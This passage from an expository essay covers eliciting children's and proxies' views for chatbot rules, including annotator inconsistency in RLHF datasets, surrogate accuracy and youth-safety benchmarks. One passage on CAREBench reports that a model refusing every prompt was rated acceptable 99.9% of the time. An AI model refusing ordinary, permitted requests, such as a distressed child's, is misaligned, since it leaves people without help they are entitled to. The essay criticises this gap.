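The bias has the same sign in both because it pushes towards yes whatever the question, while u changes sign because the questions are opposites. To undo the formula, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes. For 85% this is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and for 65% it is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62:

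u + b = 1.73

−u + b = 0.62

Half the difference between the two lines gives u = 0.56, and half their sum gives b = 1.18. With b removed, the formula puts support for telling a teacher at about 64%, well below the 85% from the first question. If two separate groups of 100 children each answered one of the questions, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 55% to 71% around that estimate.

The calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong for both questions, that every child has the same u and b, and that the questions really are opposites. Fritzley and Lee's results give a reason to doubt the first assumption, because their older preschoolers leaned towards no when a question made no sense. If "keep it to itself" confused some children, the bias on that question could be zero or even negative. Different assumptions fit the same two percentages perfectly and give very different results:

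| What the researcher assumes | Support for telling a teacher |
|---|---|
| Both questions have the same yes bias | 64% |
| Only the question about keeping quiet has a yes bias | 85% |
| Only the question about telling has a yes bias | 35% |
| Half of the children say yes to everything, and the rest have no bias | 70% of the rest, unknown for the others |

Asking the same children both questions can help separate these cases. If half of them say yes to everything and the rest answer consistently, no child will say no to both. If everyone has a moderate bias and answers the two questions independently, about 5% will say no to both. The researcher could also include questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the robot should eat the teacher, to see how often children say yes when they can't mean it.

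Correcting for yes-saying goes most wrong when a child means both answers. She might want the robot to tell a teacher when somebody has hurt her but keep quiet when she has lost a game. The correction would then remove a sensible distinction as if it were bias. Before applying it, the interviewer should ask some of the children who said yes to both questions to describe a time when the robot should tell and a time when it shouldn't.

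### Adults do it too

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that adults often have the same problem. If so, the problem does not justify relying on adults instead. The paper draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers without first checking that the answers express preferences at all.

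They distinguish four types of response, with examples from PRISM, in which adults rated chatbot replies:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Scores one annotator gave the same reply | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, only a task to finish | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever consideration came to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
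| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a badly designed task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

To see how common inconsistency was, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which they estimate is about one standard deviation of an annotator's score differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 adults rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. One annotator gave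 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. The message and the reply were both identical in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, and only 44 of those also had replies from the same model. An appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs, but many of these are probably different replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently. PRISM participants also saw replies side by side, so a plain greeting might have earned a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a strange one. In PluriHarms, the 673 ratings cover seven pairs of requests, and four of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. The three pairs that one researcher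 judged equivalent give a better estimate. For these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is still high for adults who only had to rate a sentence.

The evidence for the four types is thinner. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases by hand and found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that they can't estimate how common each type is overall from 44 cases chosen for being inconsistent. More than half of the cases were greetings, thanks or factual questions. Only four involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The sample therefore provides little evidence about the kind of question that matters most for a specification, such as whether a chatbot should keep a secret.

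### What happens when inconsistent people are left out

The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests, but the details suggest a smaller effect. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The published figure seems to add these two separate comparisons together, for a total of 28. Removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts, so only the changes beyond that number can be attributed to inconsistency.

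This analysis also measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistent annotators are too permissive. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm, so someone who distinguished a question about warning signs of self-harm from a request for methods could look less consistent than someone who rated everything about self-harm as dangerous. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore have excluded some of the most careful readers.

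Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that better statistical models could account for the noise. They answer that a missing view and a misread question need different remedies, and that errors which lean in one direction don't cancel out. Another is that annotators are just inattentive. They respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content, though someone can pass a check and still skim the next reply. A third objection is cost, but they say repeating a few items adds only 5% to 10% to it. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets or whether filtering would produce better reward models.

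If developers use adults' answers even when those answers contradict each other, inconsistency alone is no reason to exclude a child. But the adult results don't show that children are just as consistent, since neither dataset included children. In the survey with animated clips, five-year-olds were half as likely as 10- to 12-year-olds to pass the stricter test of consistency. Applying that test to a sample split equally between the two age groups would reduce five-year-olds from half of the sample to a third.

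Psychologists already filter children this way. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, a study of children aged 4 to 7, began with four warm-up questions about whether people own things such as a backpack or a school. The researchers excluded 21 of 83 children for answering yes to all four or no to all four. Including those children left the main results similar but changed the effects of age, which are central to a study of development. The filter was also rough, because a child answering at random has a one in eight chance of giving four identical answers, so most random answerers would pass. It would also exclude a child who sincerely said yes to all four because she thinks of the school as "my school".

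A consistency test can exclude a child who changes her mind because she is thinking hard about secrets, yet keep one who says yes to everything, since that child gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. It is safer to discard an answer than to exclude the child who gave it, and to try asking with pictures or a story before doing either. Researchers who exclude people should report the results with and without them, and how many they excluded at each age and with each disability.

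### Checks that fit into a session

Four simple checks cover most of these problems:

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question later | Answers that change for no apparent reason | The child may think her first answer was wrong, and a child who always says yes will pass |
| Reverse the wording | A habit of saying yes or no | The two versions may not be opposites, or one may be harder to understand |
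| Swap the order of the options | A habit of choosing the first or last | A child may choose differently because the question is now about someone else |
| Offer "I don't know" | A missing view | A child may use it to finish sooner or to avoid an awkward subject |

For adults, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge each annotator. At those rates, each person would have to rate about 190 items or more. A seven-year-old who answers ten questions can't provide that many, so repeats with children are better for testing the question than for judging an individual child. If 200 children answer a yes-or-no question twice and 80% give the same answer both times, the result is consistent with 60% having a settled view and 40% guessing, because children who are equally likely to guess yes or no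 will match about half the time.

The interviewer can make a repeated question less suggestive by explaining at the start that she asks some things twice to check whether her questions are good. Another person could ask the second time, or the second version could use a new character, as when Quinn replaced Rori.

Reversed questions should avoid the word "not". In *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad asked 107 Persian preschoolers positive and negative questions about a colouring activity, and found that the children tended to go along with the question rather than simply favour yes. A compliant child might say yes to "Should the robot tell?" and no to "The robot shouldn't tell, should it?" An interviewer could take the no to mean that the robot should tell, and record two matching answers from a child who had only gone along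 with the questions. "Should the robot keep it to itself?" avoids this ambiguity.

Swapping the order of the replies is the easiest check, and it also removes some of the bias. If half of the children hear the reply that keeps the secret first and half hear it last, a habit of choosing the last reply adds about equally to both. The habit then no longer biases the average towards either reply, but it still makes the children's preference look weaker than it is.

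"I don't know" has to be a real option. The woman with cerebral palsy needs a symbol for it on her screen, along with separate symbols for "it depends" and "I don't want to say". Children may need to practise giving this answer to a question they can't answer, such as what the interviewer's cat is called. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend counting such answers and never penalising people for them. If a third of children say they don't know whether a robot should tell a teacher that they are sad, a developer shouldn't count them as yes or no in proportion to the other children's answers. Some may need an explanation of what the teacher would do next, and others may never have been in that situation.

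## Parents, carers and experts who answer for someone else

Some people can't answer a question about their values however a researcher asks it, and others can't in the time available. Researchers often ask a proxy, such as a parent, carer or professional, to answer for them. A proxy may be predicting what the person would say or deciding what is best for them, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The mother at the Indiana museum knew that her daughter would let the robot tell on Ellie, but chose "no". Her answer may have been sensible as a parent's decision, but it was wrong as a record of what her daughter wanted.

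Medical researchers have measured such mismatches for decades, because they can often put the same question to both people.

### Relatives who predict a patient's choice

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide about treatment, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient named in advance. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test how well surrogates do this with patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and ask the patient whether he would want doctors to restart his heart. Separately, they ask the surrogate to predict his answer.

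*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't.

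Percentages like this can make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' answers correctly, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

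Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Because 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, they would agree by chance in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, which is poor. Patients were more evenly divided on whether they would join a certain type of clinical trial, and surrogates got about 49% of those answers right, no better than tossing a coin.

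Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors favour one answer. Suppose half of a group of people with dementia want a digital assistant to tell a relative when they miss their medication, and half don't. If their relatives predict 68% of the answers correctly and err equally in both directions, they will report that 50% want the alert, which is the correct figure for the group. If the relatives instead recognise everybody who wants the alert but only 36% of those who don't, they will still be right 68% of the time but will report that 82% want it.

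Surrogates' errors may lean towards protection or towards their own wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed that they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. They drew confidence from earlier conversations with their partner, but that confidence may be misplaced. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of what older adults know about their partners' wishes, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

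Some findings on conversation are more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles on how well carers understand the wishes of people with dementia, or people's wishes for a future in which they have it. In the studies that reported agreement as a percentage, the median was 71% and the range was 33% to 100%. Two studies by Sulmasy and colleagues found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were more accurate, but Moorman's study of 2,750 pairs found that such discussions reduced uncertainty and not errors. In an experiment with 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence that surrogates may do better when they can picture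 the situation.

One study in the review, by Whitlatch and colleagues, covered values directly. In it, 267 people with cognitive impairment rated the importance of 24 values and preferences, and their carers predicted those ratings. Carers generally knew which values mattered to the person, but they significantly underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. A developer who asked only carers might therefore list the right values but give most of them too little weight.

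### Parents and children describing the same life

Even parents, who usually know their children well, often disagree with them about how the children's lives are going. SPARCLE, a study of children with cerebral palsy in seven European countries, asked children aged 8 to 12 about their quality of life and asked parents the same questions about their child. In 2007, White-Koning and colleagues compared the answers of 500 children with those of their parents. On average, the parents gave lower scores in eight of ten areas of life, a higher score for the money the child had to spend, and about the same score for mood and emotions.

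Parents' and children's average scores can match even when many individual pairs disagree. White-Koning and colleagues counted a pair as disagreeing if their scores differed by more than half the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the children's scores were spread. By that definition, parents and children disagreed 64% of the time across the ten areas. Parents under a lot of stress tended to rate their child's quality of life lower than the child did. Parents of children who reported severe pain were more likely to rate it higher, so they could miss how badly off their child was.

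The topic of the question also matters. In a 2001 review, Eiser and Morse found that parents and children agreed more about things parents can see, such as physical ability, than about feelings and friendships. A mother can see whether her son climbs the stairs, but she has to infer whether he feels left out at lunch from what he tells her, how he behaves when he comes home, and perhaps what she remembers of her own schooldays.

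Another 318 children in SPARCLE could not answer the questionnaire themselves, mostly because of intellectual disability. Researchers depend entirely on proxies for these children and cannot check the proxies' answers against the child's own. These parents might be less accurate than parents of children who could answer, because they have fewer of the child's own words to go on, or more accurate, because they have spent years learning to read small signs. Applying the results from the 500 children who could answer to these 318 means assuming that both groups of parents are about equally accurate.

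### Adults who value an imagined child's health

Health services also rely on adults to judge how bad a health problem is for a child. The EQ-5D-Y is a short questionnaire in which children describe their health in five areas: walking about, looking after themselves, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. To turn a description into a single number, researchers ask adults from the general public to imagine a ten-year-old in that state. In one task, they say how many years in full health would be as good for the child as ten years with the problem. If they say seven, the state scores 0.7.

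Adults will usually give up fewer years of an imagined child's life than of their own to cure a health problem, which makes the child's problem look milder. If an adult values a painful condition at 0.7 for herself and 0.8 for a ten-year-old, where 1 is full health, curing it would gain 0.3 for each year of her life but only 0.2 for each year of the child's. Even if she believes the child suffers just as much, she may be unwilling to shorten a child's life in a thought experiment.

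Adolescents value health states differently from adults. In *Nothing About Us Without Us?* (2016), Ratcliffe, Huynh and colleagues compared Australian adults and adolescents on a similar questionnaire, the Child Health Utility 9D. Adults gave less weight than adolescents to being worried, sad or annoyed, and more weight to moderate or severe pain. If a health service used the adults' values, it would rate treatments for young people's anxiety as less valuable than young people themselves do.

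There are arguments for asking adults anyway. Adults pay for public health care, they have experienced more kinds of illness, and asking a child to trade away years of life could upset her. But the argument from experience is weaker for chatbots, since a 14-year-old may have spent more time talking to a companion chatbot than the adults who judge it. The concern about upsetting a child doesn't apply to most questions about a chatbot's manner or how it handles secrets.

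### Young people and outsiders reading the same messages

Computer scientists who build systems to detect bullying or sexual risk online usually pay or recruit outsiders to label the examples. A few have also collected labels from the young people themselves. Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024), in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, asked 100 people aged 13 to 21 to donate their private Instagram messages and mark any that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Six undergraduate research assistants then labelled the same messages using the same definition.

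The young people flagged 41 of the pictures, videos and recordings in these messages and the assistants flagged 645, but they agreed on only 12. The assistants missed 29 items that had bothered the young people and flagged 633 that had not.

| Share of the flagged items | Young people | Research assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as harassment | 38% | 13% |
| Labelled as sexual messages | 16% | 47% |
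| Aimed at the person individually | 88% | 13% |
| Humorous | 10% | 57% |
| Sent by a friend, where the relationship was known | 3% | 90% |

One sender kept sending a participant selfies and asking for ratings after the participant had asked them to stop. The participant marked this as harassment. The assistants thought the selfies were ordinary and didn't mark them. They did flag sexual jokes between friends, which the recipients had not minded.

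The young people's labels are not necessarily better. Some did not flag screenshots they had sent friends of themselves harassing someone else, or videos of their own drinking or drug use. The recipient of a message is the best judge of whether it made her uncomfortable, but she may be a poor judge of whether she hurt someone else. The numbers also call for some caution, because only 18 participants flagged anything in this set. In addition, two assistants searched each conversation for risks, whereas a teenager looking back through months of messages may not have bothered to mark every unpleasant one.

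Age probably explains little of the gap, because the assistants were between 18 and their early twenties and some participants were just as old. The more important difference was that the participants knew who had sent each message and what had happened before it.

In *You Don't Know How I Feel*, Kim, Razi and colleagues found that outsiders made the opposite mistake. They took 2,000 posts that did not contain the word "bully" from TalkLife, a peer-support app used mostly by people aged 15 to 24. Users choose a category for each post, and they had filed 1,200 of these under bullying. Five students who had experienced or seen bullying read the same posts and classed only 535 as bullying.

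The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. One type of model found 72% of the bullying posts when Kim and colleagues trained it on the authors' categories, but only 29% when they trained it on the students' labels. When the second version labelled a post as bullying, it was correct 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the first. This comparison favours the first version because the authors' categories also define the correct answer. An author may also have filed a post under bullying to comment on the subject, not to report being bullied. Still, a moderator relying on the second version would miss many people who had categorised their own posts as bullying.

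Outsiders thus flagged too much on Instagram and too little on TalkLife, by the young people's own standard. They didn't know about the friendship behind a crude joke on Instagram or the events that led to a vague sentence on TalkLife. A developer therefore can't correct adults' labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient. She needs labels from some of the young people themselves. Razi and colleagues (2023) collected such labels for *Sliding into My DMs* by having 150 people aged 13 to 21 label their own Instagram conversations. The participants flagged 326 of 15,547 conversations as sexually risky, and the researchers used these labels to train a detector.

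### AI datasets about teenagers

Most datasets on how AI should treat teenagers don't include such labels. One example is Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues' *IMPACTeen* (2026), which contains 1,021 short texts in which someone tries to influence a young person. A language model wrote the texts and people edited them. Five groups of five annotators then judged them: teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts. The study did not involve children, so the teenagers were all 18 or 19. Szczęsny and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset therefore doesn't fully capture teenagers' views.

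In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously if he wears ripped jeans to school. A young annotator thought the mother wanted him to stop expressing himself through his clothes, and rated the possible consequences, including low self-esteem, as significant. A communication expert thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, and rated the consequences as moderate.

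The published agreement figures don't show whether there was a generation gap, because they pool all five groups of annotators. Agreement was very high on whether the person in the text gave in (kappa 0.914) and very low on how serious the consequences might be (kappa 0.143). The low figure could reflect young people disagreeing with adults, parents disagreeing with psychologists, or general disagreement among all the annotators. The high figure is also limited, because it excludes "hard to assess" answers, which annotators gave about 45% of the time on that question.

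Other researchers could use the released data to look for a gap between the young annotators and the adults. Each text has one annotator from each group, which makes ten possible pairs, four of which include the young annotator. If those four pairs agreed much less often than the other six, the young annotators would stand out from the adults. But no text has two young annotators, so researchers couldn't tell whether young annotators agree more with one another than with adults. The 30 texts that each annotator judged twice would also help, since people who often disagree with themselves will disagree with others too.

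The dataset also gives a single official answer for the type of influence used, such as guilt or flattery. This answer normally includes only the types that at least three of the five annotators chose, so if only the young annotator noticed that a friend was using guilt, guilt would be left out. A system trained only on the official answers would miss what only young people recognised, but Szczęsny and colleagues also released the individual answers, which could be used for training.

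*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used chatbot conversations donated by 15 young people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, who chose which parts to share. The researchers divided these into 3,999 short exchanges, and three adult researchers judged 918 of them risky. The three had first labelled 15% of the exchanges separately and agreed well, with a score of 0.84. But the study did not collect the young people's own labels, so the score shows only that three specialists had a similar idea of risk.

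Several of their categories depend on values as much as on facts, including a chatbot giving relationship advice and a user relying on it too much to interpret a relationship. A shy 15-year-old might see relationship advice as one of the best reasons to use a chatbot. The researchers may still be right that it can harm her, but she could have told them what she got out of it. They then trained a detector, also called YouthSafe, which reproduced the adults' judgements on these categories far better than existing tools did.

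The parents in Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues' *CAREBench* (2026) agreed less. This test has 500 prompts, some written as if by a child in difficulty and others as if by someone trying to harm a child. Language models wrote the prompts, and specialists reviewed some of them. A panel of 30 parents judged models' replies in most categories, and a clinical psychologist judged those on mental illness, emotional dependency and using a chatbot as a therapist. When a second parent judged replies that another had already rated acceptable or unacceptable, the two agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.525). When two parents compared the same pairs of replies, they disagreed on 29.2% of 120 pairs. They preferred opposite replies in 17.5% of pairs, and only one of them saw a tie in the other 11.7%.

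Krishna-Kumar and colleagues then adjusted a panel of three AI judges to match the human ratings. On answers set aside for testing, the AI judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. This supports using the panel to test whether models meet parents' standards, but it doesn't show whether children would be satisfied with the answers, because no child rated any.

Children might well object to some replies that CAREBench's judges accept. As a check, the researchers tried a model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request," and the judges rated it acceptable 99.9% of the time. By design, CAREBench doesn't test for excessive refusal, and refusing is the right response to a stranger who wants help finding a child. But one of the prompts comes from a child who feels empty and abandoned after her parents took away her phone. She would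 probably find that refusal cold, and an adult who cared for her would hardly call it good.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, show that the answers also depend on which adults are asked. They interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology about excerpts from real conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had with companion chatbots. Parents tended to see a high risk as soon as suicide or flirting came up, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated mentions of self-harm or growing dependence. Parents wanted to be told about a broad range of subjects, including sex, drugs and bullying, but experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis.

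The experts' approach has an advantage, since a single mention of death may come from a song or a history lesson. But a parent may know about an earlier crisis that makes a single mention alarming. These parents lacked such knowledge because they were reading conversations from other people's children. Some of their concerns were about their own families' beliefs, such as the worry that a chatbot might promote different values on sexual identity or politics. That concern is legitimate, but a teenager may want to talk to the chatbot precisely because they are questioning those beliefs. The young people who supplied the conversations were not interviewed. Teenagers may have had no say in OpenAI's Under-18 Principles either.

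### Language models as proxies

A language model is a much cheaper proxy than a psychologist, and on some tasks it is at least as accurate as a stranger. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 American adults to share their own social media posts, 729 in total, and tick the emotions they had expressed in each, from a list of 27 or "neutral". Other people and five language models then guessed which emotions each poster had ticked.

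| Who guessed | Share of their choices that were right (precision) | Share of the authors' emotions they found (recall) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the author | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| People of the same age group, gender and race | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

The models' choices were right no more often than those of people similar to the author. The models found more of the authors' emotions, apparently because they selected more emotions overall. For grief, sadness and curiosity, similar people did at least as well as the models. Newer models may well do better, but even the best result here missed half of the authors' emotions. The youngest authors were 18, so the study doesn't show how well people or models would recognise a 12-year-old's emotions.

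People scored only 0.04 higher when they shared the author's age group, gender and race, and telling the models about the author's background also helped only slightly. This is a reason to doubt that telling a model to answer as a ten-year-old girl will capture a child's views, since a few facts about a person are little help in working out what she feels.

Such a method can still look accurate. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) predicted patients' choices with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule was that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right 78.5% of the time, while surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, which were easier than most.

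The rule needed no information about the individual patient beyond the medical situation, so it was wrong about everyone who held a minority view. In one survey it drew on, 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule based on that majority is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, even when their families clearly know this. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested adding information about the patient, such as age or religion, which might identify some of these people but never all of them.

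In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predicting what a patient would choose, but surrogates wanted to decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

A model that simulates children can repeat the rule's mistake on a larger scale. Suppose 80% of ten-year-olds think a chatbot should keep a birthday surprise secret, and a model gives that answer every time it plays a ten-year-old. Its answers will match those of most real children but never represent the rest. If the developer tells the model to vary its answers, it may produce the right proportions for the wrong reasons, or attribute the dissenting view to the wrong children.

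Simulating more children doesn't solve the problem, because the same model produces all of them. The formula for children who influence one another within a team applies here too. If the model makes the simulated children's answers even slightly alike, with an r of 0.1, 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. And if the model is wrong about ten-year-olds in general, all 1,000 answers will reflect the same error.

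Adult reviewers can catch only some of these errors. The psychologist who reviewed clinical prompts for CAREBench rated 73% as very realistic, and the researchers revised prompts the psychologist had flagged. A reviewer can recognise a message that no child would write, but will find it much harder to notice that the model never produced something real children would write, such as a complaint that a toy has forgotten its own name.

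A developer who wants to use simulated children should therefore first compare them with real ones. She could ask 200 children 20 questions about chatbots, give the model each child's age and ten of the answers, and have it predict the other ten. Its accuracy would mean little alone, but three comparisons would help to interpret it:

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | Whether the model knows anything about the individual child |
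| A parent's predictions | Whether the model is better than the usual proxy |
| The child's own answers two weeks later | How consistent the answers are, and so how much there is to predict |

If always guessing the most common answer is right 75% of the time and the model is right 76% of the time, the model has learned almost nothing about individuals. The developer should also check how many of the children with unusual views the model identified. The stroke study makes the same check possible for the five patients who refused the drug. The questions must be new, because the results of a published study may be in the model's training data. A model that passes the test with talkative ten-year-olds would still need separate comparisons before being used for six-year-olds or for children with intellectual disabilities.

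### Choosing what to ask a proxy

The studies suggest that a proxy's usefulness depends heavily on whether the answer is visible to an outsider. In IMPACTeen, annotators could read whether somebody had given in, but had to imagine how much it would matter to him. On Instagram, both the young people and the assistants flagged some sexually explicit images aimed at the recipient, but the assistants missed the harm in a stream of harmless-looking selfies. For a chatbot, this would divide the questions roughly as follows:

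| Question | How well a proxy can answer |
|---|---|
| Did the chatbot tell a child how to hide an injury? | Well, from the conversation alone |
| Was the dose of medicine it suggested safe for a child? | Well, if the proxy is a doctor or pharmacist |
| Did its reply comfort the child? | Poorly, because she may not have shown it |
| Does she mind if her mother reads the conversation? | Poorly, and her mother is an especially doubtful choice |
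| Does keeping a friend's secret matter more to her than avoiding trouble? | Poorly, except as a guess to check with her |

The mother in the fourth case has a stake in the answer. She may want to read the conversation because she is worried, and wanting to read it makes it easier to believe that her daughter wouldn't mind. A grandmother or an older brother might know the girl less well and still predict her answer better.

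An interviewer can make a proxy's answers more useful by asking for prediction and advice separately: "What would she say?" and "What do you think would be best for her?" Otherwise, many proxies answer the second question when asked the first. Also asking "What have you seen or heard that makes you think so?" lets the researcher judge the basis for an answer. A support worker might say that a woman who doesn't speak values her privacy, or that she turned her screen away three times last week when he sat down beside her. The second statement is more useful because another person could watch for the same behaviour and might interpret it differently.

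Researchers can also test a proxy on questions that the person is able to answer. The woman with cerebral palsy could answer 20 questions on her screen while her mother and her support worker each predicted her answers in another room. The results would show who knew her better, on which subjects, and whether either of them tended to make her sound more cautious than she is. But if she can answer 20 questions, she can probably answer the important ones, given enough time. It is better to help her do that, as supported decision-making aims to, than to find her a more accurate proxy.

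Nobody can score the proxies this way for a man who can't answer any of the questions. But his sister and his night carer could still separately describe what he does when a talking assistant starts up. If both say he covers his ears, a developer has good reason to offer him a quieter assistant. If they agree only that he has always been a private person, they may both be repeating what the family says about him.

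## How much weight the elicited views should carry

Suppose a developer has questioned the ten-year-old carefully, and she still says that a chatbot should keep her secrets from her parents. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give her answer. That depends on what the answer will be used for, so better interviewing can't settle it.

### Evidence or a say

Her answer could be evidence of what is good for her. If she says she would stop talking to a chatbot that told her mother things, the developer learns something about the likely effect of alerts and can consider it alongside what psychologists know. Her answer could also give her a say in the rule. The developer would then have a reason to follow her answer because the rule affects her, even if it thought she had chosen badly.

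A developer might ask a child for her views as evidence of which rule would be best for her, or because the developer owes her a say. If a machine could predict perfectly which rule would be best for her, only the second reason for asking would remain.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a similar distinction between annotators' evidence and their authority, and adds a role in which annotators extend the developer's own judgement. OpenAI's researchers described an early model, InstructGPT, as aligned to their own preferences, and selected annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. An annotator chosen this way has no authority and provides little independent evidence.

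Who should take part also depends on whether the children are there to supply evidence or to exercise authority. A developer that wants to learn what harms children needs to hear from children in many different situations, since a child in foster care may know of a harm that others never face. If it wants to give children a say, it needs a group that represents them. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, and that even a representative group has authority only if the company has agreed to be bound. By this standard, OpenAI's teen council can supply evidence, but it would have authority only if its members represented other teenagers and the company had promised to follow some of their decisions.

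Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem when children's views are used as evidence of their interests than when they are meant to give children a say in how AI behaves. A child who gives a different answer every week tells a developer little about her interests. This need not disqualify her from having a say, since elections count the votes of adults who make up their minds in the polling booth.

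Coyne recommends choosing the role of the elicited views separately for each kind of question. Whether a dose of medicine is safe and whether a reply sounds babyish are both questions of evidence, but the evidence comes from different people. Whether the chatbot may report a secret is a harder question, because it depends partly on facts about danger and partly on whose wishes should prevail.

### Protecting the child's interests

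Adults often overrule children to protect them, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of why this can be justified. In a 1980 essay, he argued that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A small child can't yet choose a religion or a career, but somebody can violate her right to choose before she is old enough to use it. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate the baby's future right to walk down the street. Feinberg called these rights together the right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he compared the person who protects them to a trustee, who guards them partly against the child and partly, it seems, against her parents.

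The best argument for this view is that choices made in childhood can be unusually hard to undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that such choices can shape a person's whole later life, whereas an adult is better able to change course. A ten-year-old who lets a company store everything she tells its chatbot may be unable to get it back at 25. A trustee would therefore limit what the company keeps, even if the child didn't mind.

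It is hard to decide how open a future has to be. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three versions of the right. The strong version protects every option the future adult might want, the moderate version protects a reasonable range of options, and the weak version protects only the development of the ability to choose. The strong version is too demanding. A child who trains intensively as a violinist gives up other careers, and few people would say that her parents have wronged her. The moderate version is more sensible, but Millum finds no basis in Feinberg's essay for deciding which options belong in the range.

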